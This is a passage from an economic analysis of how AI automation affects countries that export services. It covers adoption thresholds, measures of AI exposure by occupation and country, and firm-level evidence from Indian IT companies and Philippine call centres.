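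At the wage floor, when the share is above about 0.15, further AI use in local services reduces the country's value added at constant prices, even if AI costs almost nothing to run. The threshold for tradables is about 0.66. The same thresholds apply to price, so AI use in local services raises value added only if AI costs less than about 15% of what a person costs, compared with about 66% in tradables. At $0.24, adoption by the exporter therefore raises the country's value added, but adoption by the local accountant does not.

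When exporters adopt AI agents, lower costs let them sell more abroad, and the extra sales bring in foreign currency to pay for the agents. A local accounting firm that adopts AI adds to the country's payments abroad without earning any foreign currency. But its customers get cheaper accounting, so residents' consumption can rise even while national income falls.

The offset weakens when the export price falls, and AI lowers the price of what call centres sell. At the wage floor, with technology unchanged, a 10% drop in the export price reduces income by about 22% using the Brazilian figures and 12% using the Mexican ones. Brazil loses more because its output responds more strongly to costs, which also means it benefits more when AI lowers production costs.

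These results are not a forecast. The accounts describe Brazil and Mexico in 2014, before generative AI, and neither country is a small service exporter. Levy Yeyati has no data on how many tasks firms hand to agents, what the agents cost to run or how large suppliers' bargaining shares are, so the maps of gains and losses cover a range of values for each. The local-service threshold ranges from about 0.14 to 0.30 under other ways of measuring the accounts. The finding that tradables have a higher threshold is more dependable because it follows from the model's structure.

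Governments tax wages but usually not the AI that replaces workers. If the tax on wages is 20%, a worker who costs $10 takes home $8, and a firm will choose an agent that costs $9 even though the worker would accept $8. Levy Yeyati shows that a 25% tax on agents would remove this bias. The supplier may bear part of the tax. If its bargaining share is one half and its own cost is $2, it charges $6 for an agent that replaces the same worker without the tax and $5 with it, so the buyer pays $6.25 and the government collects $1.25. This assumes that the supplier negotiates, but a global AI company with one price list might not lower its price for a small country, and the tax would then raise exporters' costs.

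The country's bargaining position can worsen over time. If firms stop employing people for a task, the skills decline, and going back to human work becomes more expensive. The AI supplier can then charge more when the contract is renewed. No single firm takes this into account, because its own hiring barely affects the country's pool of skills. Competition between AI suppliers limits the price increase if switching between them is cheap.

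### When AI takes over work that people do better

Moving into the tasks that people still do better than AI, the usual advice to exporters, may not be enough. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using a model of production as a sequence of steps. A person has to check the result when AI does a single step, but when AI does several steps in a row, a person checks only the last one.

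An insurance claim might have three steps: reading the form, deciding how the policy applies and drafting the reply. A person can make the decision in two minutes, and checking a piece of AI work takes three. If AI reads and drafts while the person decides, the claim takes 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 minutes of human time. If AI does all three steps, the person checks only the final reply, which takes three minutes. Even if the AI succeeds only 70% of the time and the person has to rerun and recheck the work after each failure, the average is about 4.3 minutes. The firm therefore gives AI the decision too, even though the person is better at it.

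Change can come suddenly. AI may improve for some time without altering how a firm works, until it can reliably do a longer chain of steps and the firm hands over several at once. A period of little change is therefore weak evidence that an exporter is safe.

Demirer and colleagues tested the idea by combining ratings of what AI can do, records of what people use Anthropic's Claude for, and the order of steps in business processes. AI did consecutive steps far more often than expected by chance. Among similar steps, those next to steps done by AI were more likely to be done by AI too. Workflows used less AI when the steps suited to it were scattered. For most occupations, a language model supplied the order of the steps, but the pattern also held in processes documented by practitioners. The data describe current use and do not track what happened to suppliers abroad.

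An outsourced process is at risk of automation because the client has already separated out a series of well-defined steps that AI may be able to do. But someone still has to check the final result, and a low-wage country is a sensible place to employ that person, as Baldwin argues.

### Conditions for gain and loss

| What matters | Exporter's income tends to rise | Exporter's income tends to fall |
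|---|---|---|
| AI's price for the whole job | Above the supplier's price, after allowing for quality | Below the supplier's price |
| Clients' response to lower prices | They buy much more | They buy about the same amount |
| Adoption | Local firms adopt before competitors | Competitors adopt first |
| Price of foreign AI | Close to what it costs to run | Close to what a person costs |
| Other jobs | Similar pay | Wages already at the floor |
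| Steps that suit AI | Scattered through the process | In one unbroken run |

These conditions can occur together, as they might for the call centre that keeps $80 of every $100 it earns and spends the other $20 on imports. If its price falls by 20% and it pays a tenth of its new revenue to a foreign AI supplier, work that used to sell for $100 will sell for $80. Of that, $20 will still go on the old imports and $8 on AI, leaving $52. The centre will then have to handle 54% more calls for the country to earn what it did before. If AI has doubled the number of calls each worker can handle, the centre will need 23% fewer staff to do that, so the country's income can stay the same while jobs are lost.

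## Measuring which countries are exposed

Economists measure a country's exposure to AI by averaging task exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Because these averages describe a country's workforce rather than its exports, they can miss the countries that AI could hurt most.

### Scoring tasks and occupations

In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, Felten, Raj and Seamans published one of the earliest indices still in wide use. They linked ten AI capabilities, such as image recognition and language modelling, to the 52 human abilities that O*NET lists, such as oral comprehension. According to *Interpreting AI Exposure Estimates* (Hurulle and Ekanayake, 2026), computer science doctoral students judged the links at first, and people on a crowdsourcing platform did so later. An occupation scores high if it depends on abilities close to what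 AI can do. The scale is relative, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a score of 1 means that an occupation is more exposed than most, not that AI can do any particular share of its work.

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues released the most influential index for language models in 2023. They rated each O*NET task by whether AI could halve the time it takes without lowering quality:

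- **1** if a general AI system can do this on its own
- **½** if it also needs extra software, access to a company's systems or the ability to interpret images
- **0** if it cannot do this

An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by time. Suppose a customer support worker spends 50% of the week answering routine questions, 30% changing customers' accounts and 20% calming angry callers. AI can speed up the answers on its own (a score of 1), can change accounts only if someone connects it to the company's systems (½), and does not help with angry callers (0). The occupation's score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × ½ + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65.

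The weight of ½ for tasks that need extra software is a convention, and the results depend heavily on it. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) finds that, with this weight, 36.2 million US workers, or 28%, are in occupations that score above 0.5 on the index. The number falls to 5.5 million if tasks that need extra software count for nothing, and rises to 74.1 million if they count in full. Across the same range of weights, the support worker's score in the example would go from 0.5 to 0.8. For outsourced work, a weight nearer 1 is probably more realistic, because the client has already given an outside supplier access to its systems and data.

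Mouchel and colleagues also re-rated the tasks with seven newer models and adjusted the results to match how people use Anthropic's Claude. Scores rose from 0.53 to 0.86 for paralegals and from 0.50 to 0.89 for market research analysts, but fell for office and administrative support as a whole. Firms export both kinds of work, so the choice of index can change which exporters look most at risk. But the adjustment favours occupations that already use Claude a lot, and the adjustment alone moved scores towards better-paid work.

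Scores also go out of date. Hurulle and Ekanayake cite estimates by Dominski and Lee that the language models of late 2022 could do about 50% of a customer service representative's tasks, and that models two years later could do about 80%. AI has improved considerably since then, so a country score based on 2023 ratings probably understates the exposure of its call centres.

AI can replace highly exposed workers or help them, so researchers at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) combine Felten's index with a measure of how likely it is to help, called complementarity. They estimate complementarity from O*NET data on working conditions and on how much preparation a job requires. A judge and a claims clerk both work with documents, but the judge's job has higher complementarity because people want a human to be responsible for a court's decision. *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine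 Labor Market* (Cucio and Hennig 2025), an IMF working paper, classifies about a third of Philippine workers as highly exposed and about 60% of those as highly complementary. The 60% figure covers highly exposed workers in all industries, and complementarity is probably lower in jobs that foreign clients have already reduced to written procedures.

The UN's International Labour Organization (ILO) based its refined 2025 index of occupations' exposure to AI on nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations. For a sample of 2,861 tasks, 1,640 workers judged how far AI could automate each one, experts reviewed their answers, and a model trained on the results scored the remaining tasks (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, *The Jagged Global Economy*, 2026). The ILO then groups occupations by their average score and by how much the scores vary between tasks. Occupations in which nearly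 all tasks score high go in gradient 4, the most exposed group. Those in which only some tasks score high go in gradient 1, where AI is more likely to help with part of the job than to replace the worker.

### From occupations to countries

To score a country, researchers multiply each occupation's score by its share of employment and add up the results:

**country's score = sum over occupations of (share of workers in the occupation × occupation's score)**

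Murugan and colleagues measured exposure in 141 countries using the ILO's scores. Burundi, where most people farm, scored lowest at 0.14, and Luxembourg scored highest at 0.37. The share of workers in white-collar jobs alone accounts for 91% of the variation between countries. These jobs make up 61% of employment in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique.

The choice of index greatly affects counts of exposed American workers but hardly affects the ranking of countries. Paul, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Labor Market Shock*, calculated national scores with both Felten's index and Eloundou's, and the two sets had a correlation of 0.99. National scores predict how much people in each country use Claude, ChatGPT and similar tools, but they added almost nothing to the prediction when Murugan and colleagues accounted for the white-collar share and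 national income. A national score is therefore close to a count of office jobs, whether those jobs serve domestic or foreign customers.

### Why poorer countries score lower

In *Disruption without Dividend?* (2026), ILO and World Bank researchers Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler estimate that about 32% of jobs in high-income countries and about 15% in low-income ones are exposed to generative AI. Their study covers 135 countries with two thirds of the world's employment. Most of the gap comes from jobs at high risk of automation (gradients 3 and 4). These make up less than 3% of employment in low-income countries, compared with about 17% of women's employment and 11% of men's in high-income ones. Jobs that AI is more likely to assist are spread more evenly.

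A lack of internet access may delay the benefits of AI more than the losses. In the countries with suitable data, AI could assist 442 million jobs, but workers without internet access hold 67 million of them. By contrast, 72% of the graduates in low-income countries whose jobs face automation are already online, and they hold some of the best jobs in those countries.

Gmyrek and colleagues fear a "white-collar bypass", in which AI takes over clerical work before poorer countries have created many clerical jobs. Such work gave many women and young people in today's rich countries their first good job. The bypass would resemble premature deindustrialisation, but in office work, and it would be hard to see in the data because the jobs would never have been created. The danger is greatest for countries that hope to build an outsourcing industry, such as Rwanda and Kenya, while countries that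 already have one face the loss of existing jobs.

The standard exposure scores assume that people with the same job title do the same tasks everywhere. To test this, Gmyrek and colleagues used skills surveys from 46 countries, in which workers reported how often they read, solve problems, use computers or do physical work. Even in highly exposed occupations, workers in middle-income countries did fewer non-routine analytical tasks, the kind generative AI affects most. When the researchers predicted exposure from tasks instead of job titles, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell in the ranking and Japan rose. They conclude that the usual scores overstate exposure in poorer countries.

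The direction of that correction is plausible, but its size is uncertain. In the surveys of poorer countries, 38% of workers on average did not answer the questions about reading, so the researchers inferred their tasks from how much they used computers. A country where fewer people use computers therefore gets a lower analytical score almost automatically. The surveys also date from 2012 to 2016. Lewandowski, Madoń and Park's *Workers' exposure to AI across development stages* (2025) adjusted Felten's index for tasks in 108 countries and reached a similar conclusion. It put workers' exposure in low-income countries about 0.8 US standard deviations below that in high-income countries, largely because of differences within occupations.

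Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, also account for conditions in each country. They had a language model judge whether current technology could feasibly take over a meaningful part of each of 18,797 tasks in each of 124 economies. The model also recorded whether the technology would replace or assist workers, and whether AI was central to it. The share of tasks judged exposed ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. In low-income countries, 43.2% of tasks on average were judged exposed under US conditions but not under local ones, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries.

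These percentages are not comparable with the ILO and World Bank shares because they count tasks instead of jobs and cover every kind of automation, including factory robots and simple rule-based software. AI is central to about 35% of the exposed tasks in the poorest countries and more than 70% in the richest. Technology could either replace or assist workers in about half of the exposed tasks. In every country, the tasks where it could only replace workers outnumber those where it could only assist them.

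Garg and colleagues tested a language model's country-specific scores against data on real firms, because the scores might only have reflected an assumption that richer countries automate more. They left out one country at a time and predicted how advanced its firms' technology was. The country-specific scores gave better predictions than fixed industry scores in 11 of 12 countries, with errors 12.6% lower overall. In European data, adding the country-specific scores to fixed scores and measures of readiness improved predictions of firms' AI use in 19 of 23 countries. The scores are less reliable for individual tasks, where their correlation with Claude use is only about 0.02, compared with about 0.2 for broader work activities.

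These downward corrections may be misleading for service exporters. A bank clerk in a poor country may keep paper records and serve customers at a counter, but a clerk in the same city who processes American insurance claims works with digital records, under procedures the client wrote. The client can also automate the work on its own. An exported job's exposure therefore depends on whether automation is feasible for the American client, so the US score is probably a better guide than the local one.

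### Exposure and unemployment

If exposure had already led to many job losses, unemployment might have risen faster in countries with higher scores. Paul and colleagues tested this for 133 countries between 2010 and 2024. They calculated each country's exposure from its 2010 mix of occupations, so that later changes in employment could not affect it. They also controlled for income, population, inflation, growth and the size of each sector. To isolate the effect of language models after 2022, they used an index of government readiness for AI as an instrument, a variable meant to affect unemployment only through AI.

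After 2018, unemployment was about 0.6 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of exposure. Paul and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI mostly assisted workers, but their own check weakens that interpretation because unemployment in the more exposed countries was already falling faster between 2014–16 and 2017–19. Government readiness also predicted this earlier fall, which casts doubt on its use as an instrument.

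The estimated effect of exposure on unemployment after 2022 is not statistically significant, but it is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval implies that a country one standard deviation more exposed could have had unemployment anywhere from 0.3 points lower to 0.8 points higher. If a small country employed 5% of its workers in an exported service, and a fifth of them lost their jobs and found no others, its unemployment rate would rise by one point. That would be a serious loss for the country, but the country is only one of 133 observations. If it had a low national exposure score, the rise would weaken the measured link between exposure and unemployment.

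Data on the trade itself show larger effects. Gmyrek and colleagues cite a study by Betai and Chen (2025) of one of the largest online labour marketplaces, where most clients are in high-income countries and most workers are in developing ones. After ChatGPT's release, outsourced positions fell by 39% on average and the total value of contracts fell by 48%, with the sharpest falls in the skills that AI could most easily automate. A relatively small group of workers moved to more complex and valuable tasks. Like other freelance data, these figures probably overstate the effect on established exporters.

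### Weighting by exports

National exposure scores don't capture the danger to exporters because they weight every job equally. Suppose 5% of workers in country A produce an exported service that scores 0.8, and everyone else does work that scores 0.2. The national score is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.23. Country B scores 0.35 because it has many office workers in government, schools and local banks, but it exports goods whose production scores 0.25. B's national score is much higher than A's, even though its exports are much less exposed.

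An export-weighted score uses shares of export earnings instead of shares of employment:

**export-weighted score = sum over exports of (share of export earnings × score of the work that produces them)**

If the exposed service, which scores 0.8, brings in half of A's export earnings and the work behind its other exports scores 0.2, A's export-weighted score is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. B's is 0.25, so the ranking reverses. AI could change far more jobs in B, but most of those jobs serve residents, whereas A could lose much of the foreign currency that pays for its imports.

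Real exporters can look like country A. Outsourcing provided 3.8% of Philippine employment in 2024 but about 64% of services exports, according to AMRO, which monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia. In India, according to Paul and colleagues, large agricultural and informal sectors keep the national score low, although the 5.4 million workers in formal IT services are among the most exposed in the world.

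Nobody appears to have published an export-weighted index. The nearest equivalent is by Murugan and colleagues, who adjust countries' exposure scores for remittances, the money that migrants send home. Tajikistan scores 0.22, but many Tajik families live on wages earned in Russia, which scores 0.30. Counting this income raises Tajikistan's score to 0.30. The same reasoning would apply to income from exported services.

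*Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor?* (Bjurman Bergman and Wang, 2025), a World Bank study, uses export data but does not combine them with exposure scores. It sorts countries by how much they rely on digital services exports and by the skills of their digital workforce, which it estimates from software developers' activity. It places the Philippines among "mature lower-skilled exporters", the group it identifies as most likely to miss the benefits of AI and suffer job losses. Other studies link exports to AI investment or readiness rather than exposure. For example, *Artificial intelligence, services globalisation and income inequality* (Cornelli, Frost and Mishra, 2023) found that countries with more AI investment between 2010 and 2019 exported more modern services, but its data end before ChatGPT's release.

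An export-weighted index would be hard to build because trade statistics record the type of service sold, not the occupations that produced it. Industry exposure scores are a possible substitute. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) gives job postings in finance an average score of 0.58, those in professional services 0.55 and those in hotels and restaurants 0.24. But administrative and support services, the industry that includes call centres, score only 0.38, less than manufacturing at 0.45. That industry also includes cleaners, security guards and refuse collectors, and AI can do much less of their work. A country that used this figure for its call centres would badly underestimate their exposure.

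The first-round loss depends on a country's export-weighted score, the size of its exports, and the share of earnings kept at home, so even a good score is not enough to estimate it. For example, a score of 0.5 matters little to a country whose exports equal 3% of GDP.

### What exposure scores leave out

Blinder's scores showed which jobs could move abroad, without predicting which would. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that AI exposure scores have a similar limit, because they measure whether adoption is feasible, not how likely or fast it is. In the evidence they review, American companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of workers aged 22–25 by 13%, while the effects in Denmark were below 1%, even though the standard scores for an occupation are the same in both countries. Speed matters especially to a small exporter, which could absorb a decline over 15 years by hiring fewer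 new graduates but might not find other work for thousands of people if the decline took two years.

The scores also leave out demand, so a support worker who scores 0.65 could work in a growing industry or a shrinking one. They miss new work too, because researchers can rate only the tasks on existing lists, and the international classification behind most country scores dates from 2008. Adding up exposed jobs therefore shows possible losses but not the jobs that might replace them. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues know of no academic study that systematically tries to predict new occupations.

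For an exporter, the largest gap in exposure scores is that they are the same whether or not the work stays in the country. Bjurman Bergman and Wang point out that a client who wants to automate support in-house must pay for the AI system up front and keep staff who can run it. A client unwilling to do this may leave the work with its supplier at a much lower price, which could suit suppliers that also develop software. Security rules or political tensions may lead clients to move sensitive work closer to home, even if the supplier abroad uses AI well.

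## India: what firm-level data show about outsourcing and AI

India has the best data on what happens inside firms that sell cognitive work abroad, though it is too large to count as a small service exporter. Its biggest IT companies publish staff numbers and revenue every quarter, researchers can use millions of online job adverts, and one preprint follows individual firms through two waves of AI.

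India's IT and outsourcing industry provided 5.4 million jobs and contributed 7.5% of GDP in 2023, according to the World Bank's *South Asia Development Update* (2025). Nasscom, the industry's trade association, expected about six million direct jobs and more than $315 billion in revenue in the financial year ending in March 2026, according to Policy Circle's *India's outsourcing industry threatened by AI boom*. These totals include sales to Indian customers, so exports alone are smaller.

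Company accounts can be used to estimate roughly how much of the IT industry's revenue stays in India. Mishra, Kedia and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Jobs: This Time Is No Different*, found that wages at about 750 IT companies rose from 37% of revenue in 2020–21 to 49% in 2024–25. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) and Infosys, the two largest, have operating margins of 24% and 21%, according to Dhruvaraj (2026), in *India’s IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*. Wages and profits together therefore come to about 70% of revenue, though some of that goes to staff and shareholders abroad. If India lost a quarter of the industry's sales, the loss before knock-on effects would be about 1.3% of GDP at that share, and at most 1.9% if all the revenue stayed in India.

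### A low national score and a very exposed industry

India ranks 123rd of 149 countries in overall AI exposure, according to *The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* (2026), a preprint on Indian IT firms. IT workers barely affect that ranking because they are about 1% of the workforce. If they all had an exposure score of 0.8 and everyone else had 0.2, the national average would be 0.206.

### Thirteen firms and two shocks

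The preprint covers 13 listed IT firms over the financial years 2010 to 2025, with 180 yearly observations. It measures each firm's exposure by averaging Eloundou's occupation scores across the firm's lines of business, weighted by size.

It then asks whether the more exposed firms changed course after two shocks: the spread of cloud computing and deep learning in 2015–16, and the arrival of large language models in 2022. In simplified form, the model is

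**outcome = firm effect + year effect + β₁ × exposure (after 2015–16) + β₂ × exposure (after 2022)**

The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms, and the year effect removes events that affect all firms equally. β then measures the extra change at firms with more exposure.

After 2022, each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with annual net hiring about 0.4 percentage points lower and revenue per worker about 8% higher, though both estimates are imprecise. The raw hiring averages differ much more. Annual net hiring fell from 8.3% of staff to 3.1% at high-exposure firms but stayed near 7.7% at low-exposure firms, which do engineering and research work.

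With only the better-documented observations, the hiring estimate grows about tenfold, to 3.9 points per standard deviation, and becomes statistically significant at the 5% level. Such a large change is a reason for caution. If the two groups of firms were two standard deviations apart, the full-panel estimate would account for less than one point of the five-point fall, while the estimate from the better-documented observations would account for more than the whole fall. Thirteen firms are also too few for the usual significance tests to be reliable.

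The preprint interprets the results as AI assisting workers rather than displacing them, because the exposed firms kept growing and earned more per worker. That interpretation is reasonable for people already employed, but for a graduate who would have been hired by one of these firms in 2021 and could not be in 2024, slower hiring has much the same effect as displacement.

The bigger problem is that the language-model shock arrived just as the pandemic boom in IT spending ended. Mishra and colleagues note that revenue growth at listed IT companies fell from double digits during the pandemic to single digits in 2023–24 and 2024–25. The year effect controls for this slump only if it hit all 13 firms equally, but engineering firms may have had steadier clients than firms that maintain software for banks.

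The 2015–16 shock had no such effect on hiring. But Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues (2023), using job adverts from India's largest jobs website over roughly the same period, found that service-sector establishments that began looking for AI skills cut their other postings and offered lower wages, especially for managers and professionals. Both results can be true, since Copestake and colleagues studied adverts across all services, while the preprint studied total staff at IT firms, some of which were selling the new technology.

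### Fewer postings, more exports

The World Bank analysed 28 million job adverts posted in South Asia between 2020 and 2025, most of them for white-collar work in Indian cities. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, monthly postings fell by about 20% in the occupations most exposed to AI and least complementary to it. Postings for call-centre agents fell by 24% relative to those for machine operators, while postings for exposed but highly complementary jobs, such as lawyers and architects, kept pace with the rest.

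Job postings in business services grew 35% more slowly than other postings, and their advertised wages fell by 8% relative to those elsewhere. Business services also adopted AI faster: by March 2025, 12% of their postings listed AI skills, against 4% elsewhere. Entry-level jobs as exposed to AI as a software developer's grew 21% more slowly than those as exposed as an electrician's, while senior roles were unaffected. Exports of technology services kept growing rapidly throughout.

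In *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (2026), Ohnsorge, the World Bank's chief economist for South Asia, summarises this as rapid AI adoption in BPO, alongside surging exports and job losses among younger, upper-middle-skilled workers. The data don't establish job losses, because the adverts measure hiring and the falls are relative to other occupations. Listings for the jobs most exposed to AI and least complementary to it still grew by 41%, compared with 96% for the least exposed.

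The drop in postings also began immediately after ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have reorganised work around it. Some of the drop was therefore probably due to the end of the pandemic hiring boom, which had been strongest in the same technical jobs.

With support from OpenAI, Mishra and colleagues surveyed 651 respondents at IT firms in ten Indian cities between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these respondents, 65% reported that AI had reduced hiring and 24% that it had increased it. Over the previous two years, entry-level employment had fallen at 55% of firms and risen at 35%. Mid-level employment had risen at 42% and fallen at 25%, and senior employment had not changed at 82%. Each response counts equally, regardless of the firm's size.

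The survey's findings on software developers differ from the World Bank's. Firms reported the strongest growth in demand for the occupations they considered most exposed, including developers and statisticians. Part of this growth comes from the scoring, which counts "increased a lot" as +1.5 and any decrease as −1. If half the firms reported a large increase and half a decrease, demand would appear to rise. Mishra and colleagues also acknowledge that firms may apply AI first where demand is already growing.

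### How exports can rise while hiring falls

Both results follow from staff turnover. Suppose a firm has 10,000 staff and 13% leave each year, close to the current rate at TCS and Infosys. If sales grow by 8% and each worker produces as much as before, the firm needs 10,800 people and must hire 2,100. If AI also raises output per worker by 8%, the firm needs only 10,000 people and hires 1,300. Hiring is 38% lower, even though sales have grown and nobody has lost a job. Graduates are affected first because they fill many of the vacancies.

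Weak demand has a similar effect on hiring:

| People hired in the year | Sales grow 8% | Sales grow 3% |
|---|---|---|
| No gain in output per worker | 2,100 | 1,600 |
| 8% gain in output per worker | 1,300 | 840 |

Hiring figures alone therefore cannot distinguish the effects of AI from those of a slump. Revenue per worker is more useful because it rises with AI and stays flat in a pure slump. But it does not rise with AI if clients demand price cuts that match the whole productivity gain.

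In the long run, it matters more whether Indian firms or their foreign clients do the automating. The World Bank points out that Indian firms that automate their own work become more productive, but foreign clients that automate that work could push South Asia out of the supply chain. Growing exports suggest that automation by Indian firms has had the larger effect so far.

### The latest company figures

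India's five largest IT firms added 16,055 staff between April and September 2026, up from 3,097 a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The earlier figure was low because TCS's headcount had fallen by 19,755 in a single quarter, after the company announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,200 middle and senior management jobs (Reuters, 2025). According to The Wire, TCS's head of human resources told investors that the company had released about 6,000 people and that the fall also included people who left voluntarily, although press reports often call it a layoff of 20,000.

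The September 2026 staff numbers below come from company results reported in IANS's *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore in FY27* (2026), EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *HCLTech Adds 6,450 Employees In September Quarter* (2026). The revenue growth figures exclude exchange-rate changes and come from EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026).

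| Company | Staff, 30 September 2026 | Change in the quarter | Revenue growth in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 598,056 | +4,258 (0.7%) | 0.5% |
| Infosys | 332,542 | +4,480 (1.4%) | 1.2% |
| HCLTech | 230,339 | +6,450 (2.9%) | 2.3% |

Wipro's revenue was flat and its headcount fell. TCS still has about 15,000 fewer staff than in June 2025, and Infosys has only 551 more than a year ago. TCS's revenue rose 11.2% over the year in rupees, according to Business Today's *TCS Q2 FY27 results* (2026). A weaker rupee probably explains much of that, since the research firm UnearthInsight puts the industry's growth at 2–4%.

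At all three companies in the table, staff numbers grew slightly faster than revenue, the opposite of what automation should produce. One explanation is that many recruits are new graduates still in training and not yet earning fees. Another is that clients are taking the productivity gains as lower prices. Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) attributes weak demand to a combination of economic uncertainty, geopolitics and AI-related pressure on prices, but the published accounts do not show how much each contributed.

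Some executives attribute job cuts to AI. In 2025 HCLTech's chief executive told analysts that productivity improvements had released "a good amount of people" and that the company could not easily redeploy all of them, according to a review of earnings calls by the brokerage Zerodha.

The hiring pattern may also have changed since the World Bank's data ended in March 2025. Graduates now make up 60–65% of net additions at the top five firms, according to UnearthInsight, and TCS expects to hire 25,000 this year. The head of the staffing firm TeamLease Digital told Business Standard that job losses are concentrated among people with five to 12 years' experience in software maintenance, manual testing and basic support, where AI is reducing routine work. Graduates cost less than these workers, and AI tools tend to help beginners most, so a firm may now prefer a graduate with an AI assistant.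 Large firms also recruit on university campuses, and online adverts may not capture that hiring.

Headcounts at outsourcing companies don't include staff at the offices that multinationals open in India to do their own work. If an American bank ends its contract with TCS and hires the same number of people at its own centre in Hyderabad, TCS shrinks, but India's total jobs and exports don't fall. Nasscom's count of jobs rose by about 600,000 in roughly three years, while the largest firms have barely grown over the past year, so much of the increase probably came from these centres and from smaller companies.

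### What carries over to a smaller exporter

Layoffs are a poor early warning for an exporter of any size. An industry with high turnover, as call centres often have, can shrink quickly without layoffs by not replacing workers who leave.

A fall in hiring would affect a much larger share of young people in a small country. If hiring falls from 21% of staff a year to 13%, as in the example above, India loses about 430,000 openings a year. That equals 3.5% of the roughly 12.5 million people who start work there each year, assuming careers last 40 years. In a country with a million workers, 50,000 of them in the export industry, the same fall removes 4,000 openings a year, equal to 16% of the 25,000 people who start work.

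India also has more ways to replace lost export work. TCS reports AI-related revenue of $3.1 billion a year, roughly a tenth of its sales. India's large home market and many other industries can employ some of the workers exporters no longer need. A country whose exporters mainly answer calls for a few foreign clients could get the productivity gains without the growth in sales that has protected Indian jobs.

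In the World Bank's data, the smaller exporter most like India is Sri Lanka, which also relies on IT exports. Its workforce is among the most exposed to AI in South Asia, while India's is among the least. The share of exposed jobs that are highly complementary with AI is the lowest in the region in Sri Lanka and the highest in India. Sri Lanka also scores below the average for developing economies on the IMF's measures of preparedness for AI, and India does not. Sri Lankan employers do want AI skills, which appeared in 7.3% of white-collar adverts in 2025, compared with 5.8% in India. These figures suggest that Sri Lanka is more vulnerable than India, but they do not measure any losses there, and the vast majority of the adverts behind the World Bank's hiring estimates are Indian.

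## The Philippines: an outsourcing industry that is still growing

Philippine outsourcing firms mainly answer customers' calls and messages, while India's exporters mostly write and maintain software. Many people expected AI to take over customer support first. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of job categories that would be "totally, totally gone" and singled out customer support. By May 2026 he was "delighted to be wrong" about how quickly AI would displace jobs (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*). Philippine outsourcing firms kept growing between the two statements.

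### What the industry earns

The Philippine industry, which includes IT services as well as business process outsourcing, employed 1.89 million people in 2025, 3.7% more than in 2024, according to trade association data in *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026). Contact centres added about 60,000 workers, bringing their total to 1.68 million, or 89% of the industry's jobs. Their revenue rose 6.9% to $33.9 billion, out of about $40 billion for the whole industry.

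The industry's revenue equals between 8% and 9% of Philippine GDP, which was roughly $460 billion in 2024. Filipinos working abroad sent home about $38 billion that year, so outsourcing and migration now bring in similar amounts of foreign currency. However, remittances go straight to Filipino households, while part of the outsourcing revenue leaves the country.

The World Bank's figure is lower, at $29.4 billion of digitally delivered services exports in 2023, or about 7% of that year's GDP, according to Manila Bulletin's *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines' global success* (2025). That is still seven times the 2005 level. The industry provides only 3.7% of the country's jobs, but its contact centres employ about 40% of the world's customer experience management workforce. About three quarters of their clients are in the United States.

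It is harder to establish how much of the revenue stays in the Philippines. Most contact-centre companies are foreign-owned, and foreign investors have bought many of the successful local ones. The World Bank researchers Bjurman Bergman and Wang warn that profits therefore go abroad, and that more of the revenue will too if firms pay for AI developed or hosted elsewhere. If 60–80% of revenue stays in the country, losing a quarter of sales would cost it 1.3–1.7% of GDP before knock-on effects. That is close to the estimate for India, but the Philippines depends much more on a single service.

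### The lower target for 2028

In 2022 IBPAP, the industry's main trade association, set a target of 2.5 million jobs and $59 billion in revenue by 2028. It lowered both figures at a briefing on 14 July 2026 (Desiderio, 2026, *IT-BPM industry lowers outlook*). IBPAP now has a faster and a slower scenario (Newsbytes.PH, 2026, *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push*). In the slower one, revenue still grows but the industry employs 40,000 fewer people than in 2025.

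The economist JC Punongbayan sees the cut as partly a correction of ambitious expectations. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), he calculates that reaching 2.5 million jobs from 1.9 million would have required growth of about 9.6% a year. The new best case of 2.14 million requires about 4%, close to the industry's 3.7% growth in 2025. At that pace, the old target was out of reach regardless of AI's future effects.

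Dividing revenue by jobs supports this reading:

| | Revenue | Workers | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, actual | $40.3 billion | 1.89 million | $21,300 |
| 2028, original target | $59.0 billion | 2.50 million | $23,600 |
| 2028, faster scenario | $50.5 billion | 2.14 million | $23,600 |
| 2028, slower scenario | $43.3 billion | 1.85 million | $23,400 |

IBPAP has cut its sales forecast but barely changed the revenue it expects per worker. Its two new scenarios differ almost entirely in how much clients buy. Revenue per worker rises by about 10% over three years in both, so employment grows only if sales grow faster than that, or a little over 3% a year.

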